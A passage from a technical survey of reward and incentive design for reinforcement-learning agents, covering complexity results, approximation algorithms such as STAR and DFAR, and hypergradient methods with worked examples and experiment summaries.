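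This process is a tree, meaning that each state can be reached from only one other state. The problem is easy on trees without randomness, because every policy leads to a single end state and the designer only has to compare the end states. With randomness, the designer has to divide its budget between branches.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but it is easy to approximate. If the weights are round numbers, a short table is enough to solve it exactly. Each entry is the highest total value for a given budget, using only the items considered so far.

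| Items considered | Budget 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| first and second | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| all three | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 180 | 220 |

The last entry is the larger of two values. Without the third item, the designer gets 160. With it, the designer gets 120 plus the best it can do with the remaining 20, which is 100 according to the row above, for a total of 220. Every other entry takes just as little work, and the number of entries grows with the number of items rather than the number of sets. This method of building the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones is called dynamic programming.

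The STAR algorithm of Ben-Porat and colleagues extends this method to trees of any depth. A bonus late in the tree could change the agent's earlier choices by making the states that lead to it more attractive. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that this doesn't happen if the designer always uses the smallest bonuses that induce a given policy, because these leave the agent, in every state, with exactly the return it would have had without bonuses.

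For example, suppose an agent can stop and earn 5, or continue to a second decision where its best action earns 6. The designer wants it to continue and then choose an action that earns 4. A bonus of 2 for that action raises its return to 6. The second decision is still worth 6 to the agent, so it still continues, and the designer doesn't have to reconsider the first decision.

The bonus needed for any action is therefore the gap between its Q-value and that of the agent's favourite action, both calculated as if there were no bonuses anywhere. STAR calculates all these gaps in advance. It then divides the budget into small units of size ε and works from the ends of the tree back to the start:

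1. For each action in a state and each possible budget, it finds the best way to split the budget among the states that may come next, weighting the designer's return from each by its probability.
2. It subtracts the bonus needed for the action, rounded up to a whole number of units.
3. It records the action that gives the designer the highest return for each budget.

Rounding wastes less than one unit per state. If STAR has a budget of B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states, the designer therefore gets at least as much as the best possible solution with a budget of B. Setting ε = αB/|S| turns the larger budget into B(1 + α). For trees in which each action can lead to at most k next states, and with |A| actions, the running time is proportional to

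|A| |S| k (|S|/α)³.

The calculation is slow but runs in polynomial time. Halving the overspending α makes it take eight times as long, and doubling the number of states makes it take sixteen times as long.

The guarantee compares a designer with a budget of B(1 + α) to one with a budget of B, so it is less useful if the budget is strict. The designer could stay within its limit by running STAR with a slightly smaller budget, but because of the jumps, this can mean a much smaller return. In the knapsack example, the best total is 220 with a budget of 50 and 180 with a budget of 49. Ben-Porat and colleagues also show that the designer doesn't need the extra budget if the agent is willing to give up a small part of its own return for the designer's benefit.

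### Deterministic processes

STAR doesn't work if several routes lead to the same state, because it might set aside a different budget for that state on each route, although the designer can offer only one set of bonuses there. The design problem for such processes is NP-hard even if nothing is random. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove this by reduction from the problem of finding the shortest path through a network while keeping the path's total weight below a limit.

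The second algorithm, DFAR, covers deterministic processes with a fixed number of steps H. Each policy produces a single path, which gives the agent one return and the designer another. The designer can induce a path with a budget of B exactly when the agent's own return on it is at most B below the highest return it could get. Finding the best path for the designer therefore only requires knowing which pairs of returns are possible.

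There may be exponentially many pairs, but DFAR can discard most of them. If one path from a state is at least as good for both parties as another, and better for one of them, the designer never needs the worse path. The remaining pairs form the Pareto frontier. DFAR starts at the final states and works backwards. At each state, it considers each action, adds the immediate rewards to the pairs on the frontier of the state that action leads to, and discards redundant pairs.

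Zhang and Parkes's sequence of take-or-leave choices is a deterministic process, so DFAR can solve the knapsack example. Without discounting, the eight sets of items give these pairs, with the agent's return first:

(0, 0), (−10, 60), (−20, 100), (−30, 120), (−30, 160), (−40, 180), (−50, 220), (−60, 280).

The fourth pair is redundant because the fifth gives the agent the same return and the designer a higher one. The agent's favourite path has a return of 0, so a budget of 50 allows any pair in which the agent's return is at least −50. The best of these for the designer is (−50, 220).

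Only one pair was redundant here, and a frontier can still be very long. DFAR limits its length by rounding rewards to multiples of ε. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that every reward is between 0 and 1, so a return is at most H and can take only about H/ε different values. If no route returns to an earlier state, the running time is proportional to

(|S| |A| H/ε) log(|A| H/ε).

If a route can return to an earlier state, DFAR treats each pair of state and step as a separate state. This multiplies the number of states by H and replaces the first H in the formula with H².

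The solution is exact if the rewards are already multiples of ε. This doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because the running time grows with 1/ε, and rewards with six decimal places would require ε to be one millionth. For other rewards, rounding can reduce the designer's return by up to ε at each step and require up to ε more in bonuses. Over H steps, DFAR therefore needs a budget of B + Hε to guarantee a return within Hε of the best possible with budget B. With five steps and ε = 0.01, the extra budget and the loss in return are each at most 0.05.

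Ben-Porat and colleagues compared DFAR with an exhaustive search on 10,000 random processes, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state. Without a budget, the designer's average return was 2.5, the expected total of five random rewards between 0 and 1. With a budget, DFAR did better than its guarantee and approached the true optimum as ε shrank. These processes were small enough for the exhaustive search to finish, so the experiment measured DFAR's accuracy, not its speed on large problems. The designer's and agent's rewards were also independent, whereas in practice they may conflict more sharply. The experiment did not include STAR.

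### Keeping the agent to permitted actions

A designer may care more about keeping the agent away from certain actions than about making it do one particular thing. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer that forbids some actions in some states. They call a policy admissible if it never takes a forbidden action in a state it visits. The designer can raise or lower any reward in the original reward function. It tries to change the rewards as little as possible while keeping the agent's return under the original rewards high, with a weight λ to balance the two goals. The size of the change is the Euclidean distance between the original and new rewards, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

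The agent may choose any deterministic policy whose return is within ε of the best, so the designer must make sure all of these policies are admissible. This requirement is a form of strictness margin.

One might expect this to be easier than inducing a single policy, since the designer accepts many outcomes. It is harder, because the designer has to find out which of a possibly exponential number of admissible policies is cheapest to induce. Banihashem and colleagues show that even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of

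√((|S| |A|)^(1−p))

of the minimum, unless P = NP. With 10,000 pairs of states and actions, this factor approaches 100 as p approaches 0. The result holds even if the designer ignores the agent's performance. The proof uses the exact cover problem, which asks whether one can choose from a list of three-element sets so that every element appears exactly once. Unlike the knapsack reduction, this one rules out approximation schemes such as STAR for the general problem.

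The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then deal with each state separately. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 10, the only permitted action has a reward of 4, and the permitted action's reward must be higher by at least 2. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the forbidden action's reward to 6 and raises the permitted action's to 8. Changing both rewards by 4 gives a Euclidean distance of about 5.7 from the original rewards, compared with 8 for changing only one of them.

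For other MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues replace the problem with a stricter one, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and makes it the only near-optimal behaviour in the states it visits. Any solution to this surrogate problem also satisfies the original requirements, and its objective value is worse than the true optimum by at most

(ε/μ_min) √(|S| |A|).

Here μ_min is the lowest nonzero discounted frequency with which any deterministic policy visits a state. The bound is weak if some states are rarely visited. With ε = 0.1, μ_min = 0.01 and 100 state-action pairs, it equals 100, while the objective values in the paper's experiments range from about −10 to 17. The surrogate is also NP-hard to approximate, but it lets the designer search over policies instead of reward functions.

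The local search starts with the admissible policy that performs best under the original rewards. It checks the states this policy visits, starting where the policy's action has the largest shortfall in Q-value, because inducing such actions is likely to have a high cost. In each state, it forbids the current action, finds the best remaining policy, and calculates the cost of inducing it. If the new policy improves the objective, the search adopts it, keeps the new prohibition, and starts again. It stops when no such change improves the objective. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but it may be far from the optimum.

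Banihashem and colleagues tested the search in three small simulated environments. In the first, the agent must keep away from a cliff edge on its way to a goal. In the second, it must not take the action that leads to the most valuable of three goals, because an attacker may have tampered with that action. In the third, it prefers to walk on grass that the designer wants to preserve. One of the alternatives, QGreedy, chooses the admissible policy with the smallest maximum shortfall in Q-value. Lower numbers in the table are better.

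| Policy induced | Cliff | Tampered action | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best admissible policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| QGreedy | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Local search | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the local search didn't improve on its starting policy. In the other two, it found a policy that earns less but is much easier to induce. In the environment with the tampered action, for example, that policy leads the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10. Banihashem and colleagues don't report the true optimum, so the figures show only that the search can beat simple alternatives.

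### Agents of unknown type

All these results assume that the designer knows the agent's reward. Savas and colleagues show how much harder the problem becomes if the designer knows only that the agent is one of several types, each with its own reward function. As in their version with a known reward, the designer wants to steer the agent to the designer's target states, but now the incentives must work for every type. The designer tries to minimize the expected payment for the most expensive type.

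The designer can easily find bonuses that work by offering, for each intended action, slightly more than the largest loss any type would suffer by taking it. But these bonuses may be larger than necessary. Suppose a retailer wants a customer to buy a games console and then a game. One type of customer needs a discount of 5 on the console and 1 on the game, while the other needs 2 and 4. Offering 5 and 4 works for both but costs 9. If the retailer first offers a discount of 2 on the console, only the second type accepts. The retailer then knows the customer's type and needs to give either type only 6 in total (ignoring the tiny extra amounts that prevent ties). This relies on Savas and colleagues' assumption that the agent maximizes its immediate reward. A customer who planned ahead might turn down the first offer to get a better one.

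The best strategy may therefore depend on everything the agent has done so far, and the designer has to weigh the cost of an offer against what they might learn from it. Savas and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more, so a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder.

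If the designer has to fix its offers in advance for each state and action, the problem is only NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check. This remains true if the designer may reward only one action in each state. Savas and colleagues give a mixed-integer program for both versions, along with a faster method that may find only a locally optimal solution.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if one type is dominant, meaning that it demands at least as much as every other type for every action in every state. The designer can then assume the agent is that type, and learning the true type would not reduce the worst-case cost. In the retail example neither type is dominant, because one demands more for the console and the other demands more for the game.

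### No spending limit

Zhang and Parkes left one case open in 2008: a designer that subtracts the bonuses from its return but has no limit on spending. The knapsack reduction doesn't apply to this case, and work on contracts with several agents suggests that removing a budget can make a problem easier to approximate. The survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) considers teams whose output has diminishing returns. Efficient algorithms get within a constant factor of the optimum if each agent only decides whether to work and the designer has a budget, or if each agent chooses a combination of tasks and there is no budget. *One Action Too Many* (2025) proves that when agents choose combinations of tasks and the designer has a budget, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any approximation. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient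 algorithm can guarantee a constant-factor approximation when a designer with a budget contracts with many agents one after another, even if the agents are identical.

With a single agent and no budget, the problem is easy if the designer can reward actions. The agent can always ignore the bonuses and follow its favourite policy, whose return is V(π₀, R). To make it follow π instead, the designer has to pay at least V(π₀, R) − V(π, R). Paying the gap in Q-value for each intended action, as STAR does, costs exactly this much. The designer's net return is then

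V(π, G) − [V(π₀, R) − V(π, R)] = V(π, G + R) − V(π₀, R).

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the designer only needs to solve an ordinary MDP with the reward G + R. In the inspection example, this gives the same net return of 8 as paying for the inspection directly.

This argument fails when the designer attaches bonuses to states, as Zhang and Parkes do. A bonus for reaching a state rewards the agent regardless of how it got there, so the designer may have to pay more than the agent's loss, as it did when it could pay only for clean parts. The best payments for a single decision are still easy to find. The standard method, described in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses a linear program to find the cheapest way to induce each action, then picks the action that leaves the designer with the most.

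Two papers extend this to a sequence of decisions with a fixed end. In both, the designer sees the next state but must choose its payments without seeing the action that led there. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the one-decision method at the last step and works backwards, in polynomial time. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the payments optimal for the designer at every step, and so excludes threats. A designer that commits in advance can do better by threatening to pay less later if the agent doesn't follow the intended route.

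Bollini and colleagues show that even approximating the best such commitment is NP-hard if the payments can depend only on the current step, the current state and the next state. But if the payments can depend on the whole history, the designer can summarize that history in one number, the future return it has promised the agent, and find a nearly optimal scheme in polynomial time.

These results are closely related to Zhang and Parkes's question but don't answer it, because the models differ. In Bollini and colleagues' model, the agent's costs depend on its hidden action, and the payments can change from step to step. In Zhang and Parkes's model, the agent's reward and the bonus both depend only on the state, and the bonus never changes. Their question still appears to be open, although a fast exact algorithm seems unlikely because finding the best fixed commitment is hard in Bollini and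 colleagues' similar model.

| Work | Constraint on the designer | Agent | Designer's objective | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Parkes | Limit on expected payment | Known reward, plans ahead | Return, with or without subtracting payments | NP-hard |
| Zhang and Parkes | No spending limit, bonuses for states | Known reward, plans ahead | Return minus payments | Apparently open |
| Ben-Porat and colleagues, trees | Limit on the sum of bonuses offered | Known reward, plans ahead | Return | NP-hard, but solvable with budget B(1 + α) |
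| Ben-Porat and colleagues, deterministic processes | Limit on the sum of bonuses offered | Known reward, plans ahead | Return | NP-hard, but solvable within Hε with budget B + Hε |
| Banihashem and colleagues | Agent must avoid forbidden actions | Known reward, picks any near-optimal policy | Small change in rewards, good performance | NP-hard to approximate |
| Savas and colleagues | No spending limit, agent must reach target states | Unknown type, maximizes immediate reward | Lowest worst-case payment | PSPACE-hard; NP-complete with fixed offers; polynomial with a dominant type |
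| Wu, Chen and colleagues | No total budget, payments optimal at every step | Known costs, hidden actions, plans ahead | Return minus payments | Polynomial |
| Bollini and colleagues | No total budget, commitment in advance | Known costs, hidden actions, plans ahead | Return minus payments | NP-hard to approximate without history; nearly optimal in polynomial time with it |

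## Gradients through an agent that has finished optimizing

The algorithms in the last section handle jumps in the designer's return by rounding bonuses up. Gradient methods instead model the agent so that its behaviour shifts gradually as the bonus grows. The designer can then adjust many reward parameters at once, even when the states are continuous, but has no guarantee of finding the best bonus.

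### Smoothing the agent's response

The usual way to smooth the response is to reward the agent for randomness. At each step the agent receives, on top of its other rewards, τ times the entropy of its policy in the current state,

H(π, s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

with the sum running over actions. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if it takes every action equally often. The constant τ, called the temperature, has the same units as the reward and determines how much return the agent will give up for the sake of randomness. The agent's best response is then

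π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

a formula known as the softmax. The Q-function has the same form as before, but the value of a state now includes the rewards for entropy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

The agent takes every action with positive probability, and better actions with higher probability. If one action's Q-value exceeds another's by τ, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often, and if the difference is 10τ, about 22,000 times as often. As τ approaches zero, the agent behaves more like an ordinary optimizer. For any positive τ, the best response is unique and differentiable in the bonus.

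The designer therefore no longer needs a rule for breaking ties. In the inspection example, the agent inspects half the time at a bonus of 2.5, and the designer gets 5.25, midway between the optimistic value of 6.75 and the pessimistic value of 3.75.

Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, say their main technical reason for assuming entropy regularization is that it makes the best response unique. The assumption can also describe how the agent behaves. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, obtain the same smoothness from a boundedly rational agent. If the agent does behave this way, the smooth curve is the designer's true problem rather than an approximation of it.

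### Deriving the hypergradient

Suppose the bonus b depends on parameters θ, and let ∂ stand for the derivative with respect to one of them. The hypergradient is the derivative of the designer's return, accounting for how the agent's best response changes. We derive it in four steps.

1. By the definition of V, the softmax formula is the same as π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

2. Differentiating this gives

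   ∂π(a | s) = π(a | s) [∂Q(s, a) − ∂V(s)] / τ.

Differentiating the formula for V shows that ∂V(s) is the average of ∂Q(s, a) over the agent's actions. An action therefore becomes more likely if increasing the parameter raises its Q-value by more than this average.

3. R and P don't depend on θ, so

   ∂Q(s, a) = ∂b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′).

   This is the equation for an ordinary Q-function with ∂b as the reward. Its solution is the expected discounted sum of the reward derivatives,

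   ∂Q(s, a) = E[∂b(s₀, a₀) + γ ∂b(s₁, a₁) + γ² ∂b(s₂, a₂) + …],

   for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and follows its best response from then on.

4. Let Q_G(s, a) be the designer's expected net return after the agent takes action a in state s, and let A_G(s, a) be the designer's advantage, which is Q_G(s, a) minus its average over the agent's actions in s. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the effect of a change in policy on the designer's return. Combining it with step 2 and adding the direct cost of the bonus gives

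   ∂J = E Σ γᵗ [−∂b(sₜ, aₜ) + A_G(sₜ, aₜ) ∂Q(sₜ, aₜ)/τ],

   where J is the designer's net return and the sum runs over time steps t.

The term with ∂b is the extra amount the designer pays if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The other term is the effect of the change in behaviour. It is positive if increasing the parameter mainly raises the agent's Q-values for actions that are better than average for the designer. If bonuses cost the designer nothing, the first term disappears.

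The policy gradient theorem gives the product Q_G(∂Q − ∂V), which step 4 replaces with A_G ∂Q. Kudo and colleagues call this replacement the Boltzmann covariance trick. Both products average to the covariance of Q_G and ∂Q over the agent's actions, so the replacement doesn't change the exact gradient, but it matters when the designer has to estimate the gradient from data.

The agent's own reward R doesn't appear in the final formula, so a designer that can observe the agent's policy and only adds bonuses needs to know the temperature but not R. If the designer also changes the transition probabilities, the formula gains terms that contain the agent's value function, which depends on R. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) estimates R from the agent's behaviour in that case.

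Like the exact programs, the derivation uses the same transition probabilities for the agent's forecast (step 3) and for what actually happens (step 4).

### The inspection example at temperature 0.1

The agent's Q-value for inspecting exceeds its Q-value for skipping by 0.4x − 1. At a temperature of 0.1, it therefore inspects with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(10 − 4x)).

The designer's net return is (0.5 + 0.4p)(10 − x), and its slope is

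−(0.5 + 0.4p) + 1.6p(1 − p)(10 − x).

The general formula gives the same result. At x = 2.5, the designer's advantage is 6.75 − 5.25 = 1.5 if the agent inspects and 3.75 − 5.25 = −1.5 if it skips. The derivatives of the agent's Q-values are 0.9 for inspecting and 0.5 for skipping. The average product of advantage and derivative is 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, and dividing by the temperature gives 3. Subtracting the direct cost of 0.7 gives a slope of 2.3.

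In the table below, the slope is the sum of the last two columns.

| Bonus x | Probability of inspecting | Designer's net return | Direct effect | Effect through behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 5.00 | −0.50 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 4.51 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
| 1.71 | 0.04 | 4.28 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4.38 | −0.55 | 1.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 5.25 | −0.70 | 3.00 |
| 3.09 | 0.91 | 5.98 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
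| 4 | 0.998 | 5.39 | −0.90 | 0.02 |

The best bonus is about 3.09, which gives the designer a return of 5.98, but gradient ascent starting from zero never finds it. The slope at zero is about −0.5 and the bonus can't be negative, so it stays at zero, where the return is 5. With small steps, gradient ascent leads to zero from any starting point below about 1.71 and to 3.09 from any starting point above it.

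A designer with one bonus to set could plot the whole curve and see both peaks. That is impossible with a hundred bonuses, and zero is a natural place to start the search.

### What a higher temperature gains and distorts

Raising the temperature spreads the jump over a wider range of bonuses. The next table repeats the calculation at four temperatures. Its last column shows what the designer would get by offering the same bonus to an agent that always takes its best action.

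| Temperature | Net return with no bonus | Lowest start that leads to a positive bonus | Best bonus | Net return at that bonus | Net return from a perfect optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 2.36 | 2.62 | 6.62 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 5.98 | 6.22 |
| 0.3 | 5.14 | 1.11 | 3.12 | 5.35 | 6.19 |
| 1 | 6.08 | none | 0 | 6.08 | 5.00 |

A higher temperature at first makes the better bonus easier to find, because the agent responds noticeably to smaller bonuses. But in this example, ascent from a bonus of zero fails at every temperature, because the effect through behaviour there is at most 0.36 and the direct cost is at least 0.5.

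The distortion also grows with temperature. At a temperature of 1, the agent inspects 27% of the time without any bonus, and the designer's best bonus is zero. A perfect optimizer would never inspect with no bonus.

The agent loses little by randomizing, since its expected return is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) below the best possible, where |A| is the number of actions. The designer can lose much more. At a bonus of 2.5, the agent is indifferent between always inspecting and skipping half the inspections, but the designer gets 1.5 less if it skips half.

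The softmax also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the agent has two equivalent ways of skipping the inspection, it inspects only a third of the time at a bonus of 2.5, and the designer's return falls from 5.25 to 4.75. An ordinary optimizer would treat the two ways of skipping as one. In a longer MDP, the agent also prefers states that offer more actions, because those states allow more entropy.

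A very low temperature avoids these distortions but brings back the original difficulty. At a temperature of 0.01, the slope is about 29 at a bonus of 2.5 and close to −0.5 at a bonus of 2, so the designer has to take small steps near the jump and can't detect it from the slope further away.

### Implicit differentiation and penalties

The derivation above depends on the softmax. Implicit differentiation, a general method for bilevel optimization, uses only the fact that the agent's return has a zero gradient at its best response. Let y be the parameters of the agent's policy. If the reward changes, y must change so that the gradient remains zero, which gives

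dy/dθ = −H⁻¹M.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's return with respect to y, and M contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to y and θ. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *PARL*, a method for learning rewards from human preferences.

A neural network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The Hessian may also have no inverse. If the policy is a softmax of adjustable scores, for example, adding the same number to every score in a state changes y but not the policy, so the Hessian is singular. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object that the agent's problem isn't convex, so the implicit gradient is not well defined in general. PARL needs extra assumptions to exclude such cases. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement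 Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, list an invertible Hessian and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition as two of them. The PL condition requires the squared norm of the gradient of the agent's objective to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the objective and its optimal value, so the gradient can be zero only at an optimum.

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the best response. Their designer treats the agent's policy as another variable of its own and pays a penalty if this policy is not a best response:

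maximize V(π, G) − λ [V* − V(π, R + b)] over both b and π.

V* is the highest return the agent could get with the bonus b, so the bracket is the return the agent would give up by following π. A second version penalizes violations of the agent's optimality conditions instead. Both versions need only first derivatives.

The choice of λ matters a great deal, as the inspection example shows. Suppose the designer can vary both the bonus x and the probability p of inspecting, and the agent is an ordinary optimizer. For bonuses up to 2.5, the designer maximizes

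(0.5 + 0.4p)(10 − x) − λp(1 − 0.4x).

With λ = 1, the solution is x = 0 and p = 1, with a value of 8. This is useless, because no agent would inspect for nothing. If λ is above 2.25, the solution is the correct one, x = 2.5 and p = 1. With λ = 3, gradient ascent finds it even from x = 0 and p = 0. Increasing p initially adds 4 per unit to the designer's return and only 3 per unit to the penalty, so p rises. Once p exceeds 0.625, the bonus rises too. With λ = 5, the penalty outweighs the gain from the start, so the search stays at zero.

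The penalty method can cross the gap that stops ordinary gradient ascent because it passes through policies that the agent wouldn't choose. But in Shen and colleagues' theory, keeping the agent's shortfall below a small δ requires a large λ, of order 1/δ, or 1/√δ in the version that penalizes violations of the optimality conditions. In this example, a λ of 100 would leave the search at zero.

### Methods that use the softmax

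For an agent with a softmax policy and a finite number of states, Yang and colleagues obtain the derivative without a Hessian. They differentiate the equation for V and solve for ∂V:

∂V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ ∂b_π,

where ∂b_π contains the average of ∂b over the agent's actions in each state. The matrix is the one in the linear program for a target policy, and it has an inverse whenever γ is below 1. No convexity or PL condition on the agent's problem is necessary. Their method, SoBiRL, has one version that uses a known transition model and others that learn from samples.

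In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma and colleagues estimate the hypergradient from trajectories, which are records of the states the agent visited and the actions it took. Their method, HPGD, works with any learning algorithm that brings the agent's policy close enough to the best response, and the designer doesn't need to know which one the agent uses. If the designer can also direct the agent's training, a second version stops the training after a random number of steps and corrects for the resulting error. This reduces the agent's expected number of learning steps from roughly 1/δ² to a power of log(1/δ), where δ is the error allowed in its policy.

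HPGD uses the version of the formula with ∂Q − ∂V. Estimating both derivatives for the same state takes several trajectories that start there with different actions. A simulator can restart the agent in any state, but a designer that only watches the agent may never see it in the same state twice. BC-HG, the method of Kudo and colleagues, uses the designer's advantage and ∂Q, so a single trajectory from each visited state is enough. The designer still has to estimate its own Q-function, and Kudo and colleagues also assume that the designer has access to the agent's policy and value function once the agent has finished learning.

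These formulas assume that the agent can adopt the exact softmax policy, which a neural network might only approximate. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) allows for agents that only approximate it. The method replaces the derivatives of the agent's value functions with expected sums of reward derivatives, as in step 3, and learns these sums the same way as an ordinary Q-function. It doesn't compute a Hessian, but the proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the solutions the algorithm visits and that the agent's problem satisfies the PL condition.

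The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the target for the squared length of the hypergradient.

| Method | Main requirements | Designer's steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Second derivatives, invertible Hessian | 1/ε | no bound |
| Penalty method of Shen and colleagues | Large penalty constant λ | λ/ε | no bound |
| HPGD | Softmax agent, several trajectories from the same state | 1/ε² | no bound |
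| SoBiRL with exact gradients | Softmax agent, finitely many states | 1/ε | not applicable |
| SoBiRL with sampled gradients | Softmax agent, finitely many states | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| BC-HG | Softmax agent, access to its policy and values | 1/ε², as for HPGD | no bound |
| Method of Saxena and colleagues | Nearly softmax agent, PL condition | 1/ε | 1/ε² |

The sample bound is 1/ε² because the designer takes about 1/ε steps and averages about 1/ε samples at each one. The length of the trajectories and the agent's training add only logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was 1/ε³, for a penalty method that has to balance bias in its gradient against sampling noise. With ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000,000, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The result of Saxena and colleagues also includes error terms for how badly the agent's policy class approximates the softmax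 and how badly the learned Q-function fits the true one. These errors remain however many samples the algorithm uses and however long it runs.

### What a stationary point promises

All of these guarantees concern points where the hypergradient is zero (stationary points) or nearly zero. At such a point, a small change in the bonus has almost no effect on the designer's return. The point may be the best bonus, a worse local peak, or a minimum, such as the bonus of 1.71 in the inspection example. If the bonus can't go below zero, then zero also counts as stationary, since only lowering the bonus further would improve the return. The theorems also describe the run as a whole rather than its final step. Thoma and colleagues' result, for instance, applies to a step picked at random from the run.

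The guarantees don't conflict with the NP-hardness of the problem, because the hard part is finding the global optimum, and none of these methods is guaranteed to find it.

A nearly zero gradient can be even less informative on the flat steps of the designer's return. In the knapsack example, the agent takes the third item, worth 120 to the designer, only if the bonus reaches 30. Suppose the designer starts by offering 20 and the temperature is 1. The agent then takes the item with a probability of about 0.00005, and the designer's return rises by only about 0.005 per unit of bonus. The square of this gradient is about 0.00003, well below a target of 0.01, so the starting bonus already satisfies the guarantee.

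### Experiments in four rooms

Thoma and colleagues compared HPGD with two other methods on a grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one cell and earns 1 for reaching its goal, which is equally likely to be either of two cells. A third of its moves go in a random direction. The designer earns 1 whenever the agent passes through a marked cell. It can divert the agent by imposing penalties elsewhere, but these reduce the designer's own reward in proportion to their total. The shortest path to one goal already leads through the room with the marked cell, so small penalties are enough. To divert an agent heading for the other goal, the designer has to block its path completely.

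One rival method, Adaptive Model Design, computes the hypergradient exactly. The other estimates it by comparing the designer's returns at slightly different penalties. At a temperature of 0.001 and the lowest penalty cost, HPGD achieved an average return of 0.91 over ten runs, against 0.58 for Adaptive Model Design and 0.59 for the other method. These methods used only 38% and 26% of the available penalties, respectively, and did not target the harder goal. HPGD moved away from near-zero penalties after about 5,000 steps, which Thoma and colleagues attribute to the noise in its gradient estimates.

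This was the most favourable kind of case for HPGD. It was clearly ahead in two of the nine combinations of temperature and penalty cost. The exact gradient scored higher in five, and the methods were about level in the other two. At a temperature of 0.005 and the lowest cost, for example, the exact gradient scored 1.28 and HPGD 1.17. Noise sometimes helps a search escape a poor local optimum, but a designer can't rely on it.

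Kudo and colleagues adapted the task to a single goal and gave the designer only 100 trajectories per step for a grid of 104 states. They tested temperatures of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with ten runs each, and tuned every method separately. BC-HG did best throughout. An agent at a low temperature rarely tries different actions in the same state, so HPGD did worse as the temperature fell unless it could restart the agent anywhere. One variant of HPGD differed from BC-HG only in the form of the behavioural term, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of the covariance trick.

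At a temperature of 0.001, SoBiRL, variants of HPGD and a method that ignores changes in the agent's behaviour all got stuck at zero penalties, where the designer earns nothing. The cause is the same as in the inspection example. The designer can easily calculate the direct loss from a penalty, but the benefit depends on actions that the agent almost never takes. When the estimate of the benefit is poor, the loss dominates. BC-HG avoided this here because it improves the estimate, but it follows the same gradient as HPGD, so it would not escape from zero penalties in the inspection example.

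In a second task, the designer changed the dynamics through eight parameters that set the insulation and airflow of a four-zone building, and the agent controlled the heating and cooling. BC-HG again reached the highest return in the fewest steps. The method that ignores changes in the agent's behaviour also improved steadily, because the designer's and agent's goals largely agreed, but it converged more slowly.

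### Several agents with several best responses

If the agent's objective is entropy-regularized, its best response is unique. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) does not require uniqueness. The designer offers separate payments to several agents, each of which has its own MDP and ignores the others. The designer's objective is a reward that depends on what all the agents do, minus a cost for the payments. An agent may have many optimal policies, and Wei and colleagues assume that it picks the one the designer prefers.

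As in the penalty method, the designer searches over payments and policies together. A constraint requires the agents' total return under the chosen policies to equal the highest total they could achieve. An algorithm from general bilevel optimization adjusts both sets of variables and resets the weight on the constraint at every step. The gradient of the constraint with respect to a payment is how often the chosen policy takes the rewarded action minus how often the agent's best response takes it. Raising a payment therefore helps satisfy the constraint if the chosen policy takes the rewarded action more often than the best response does.

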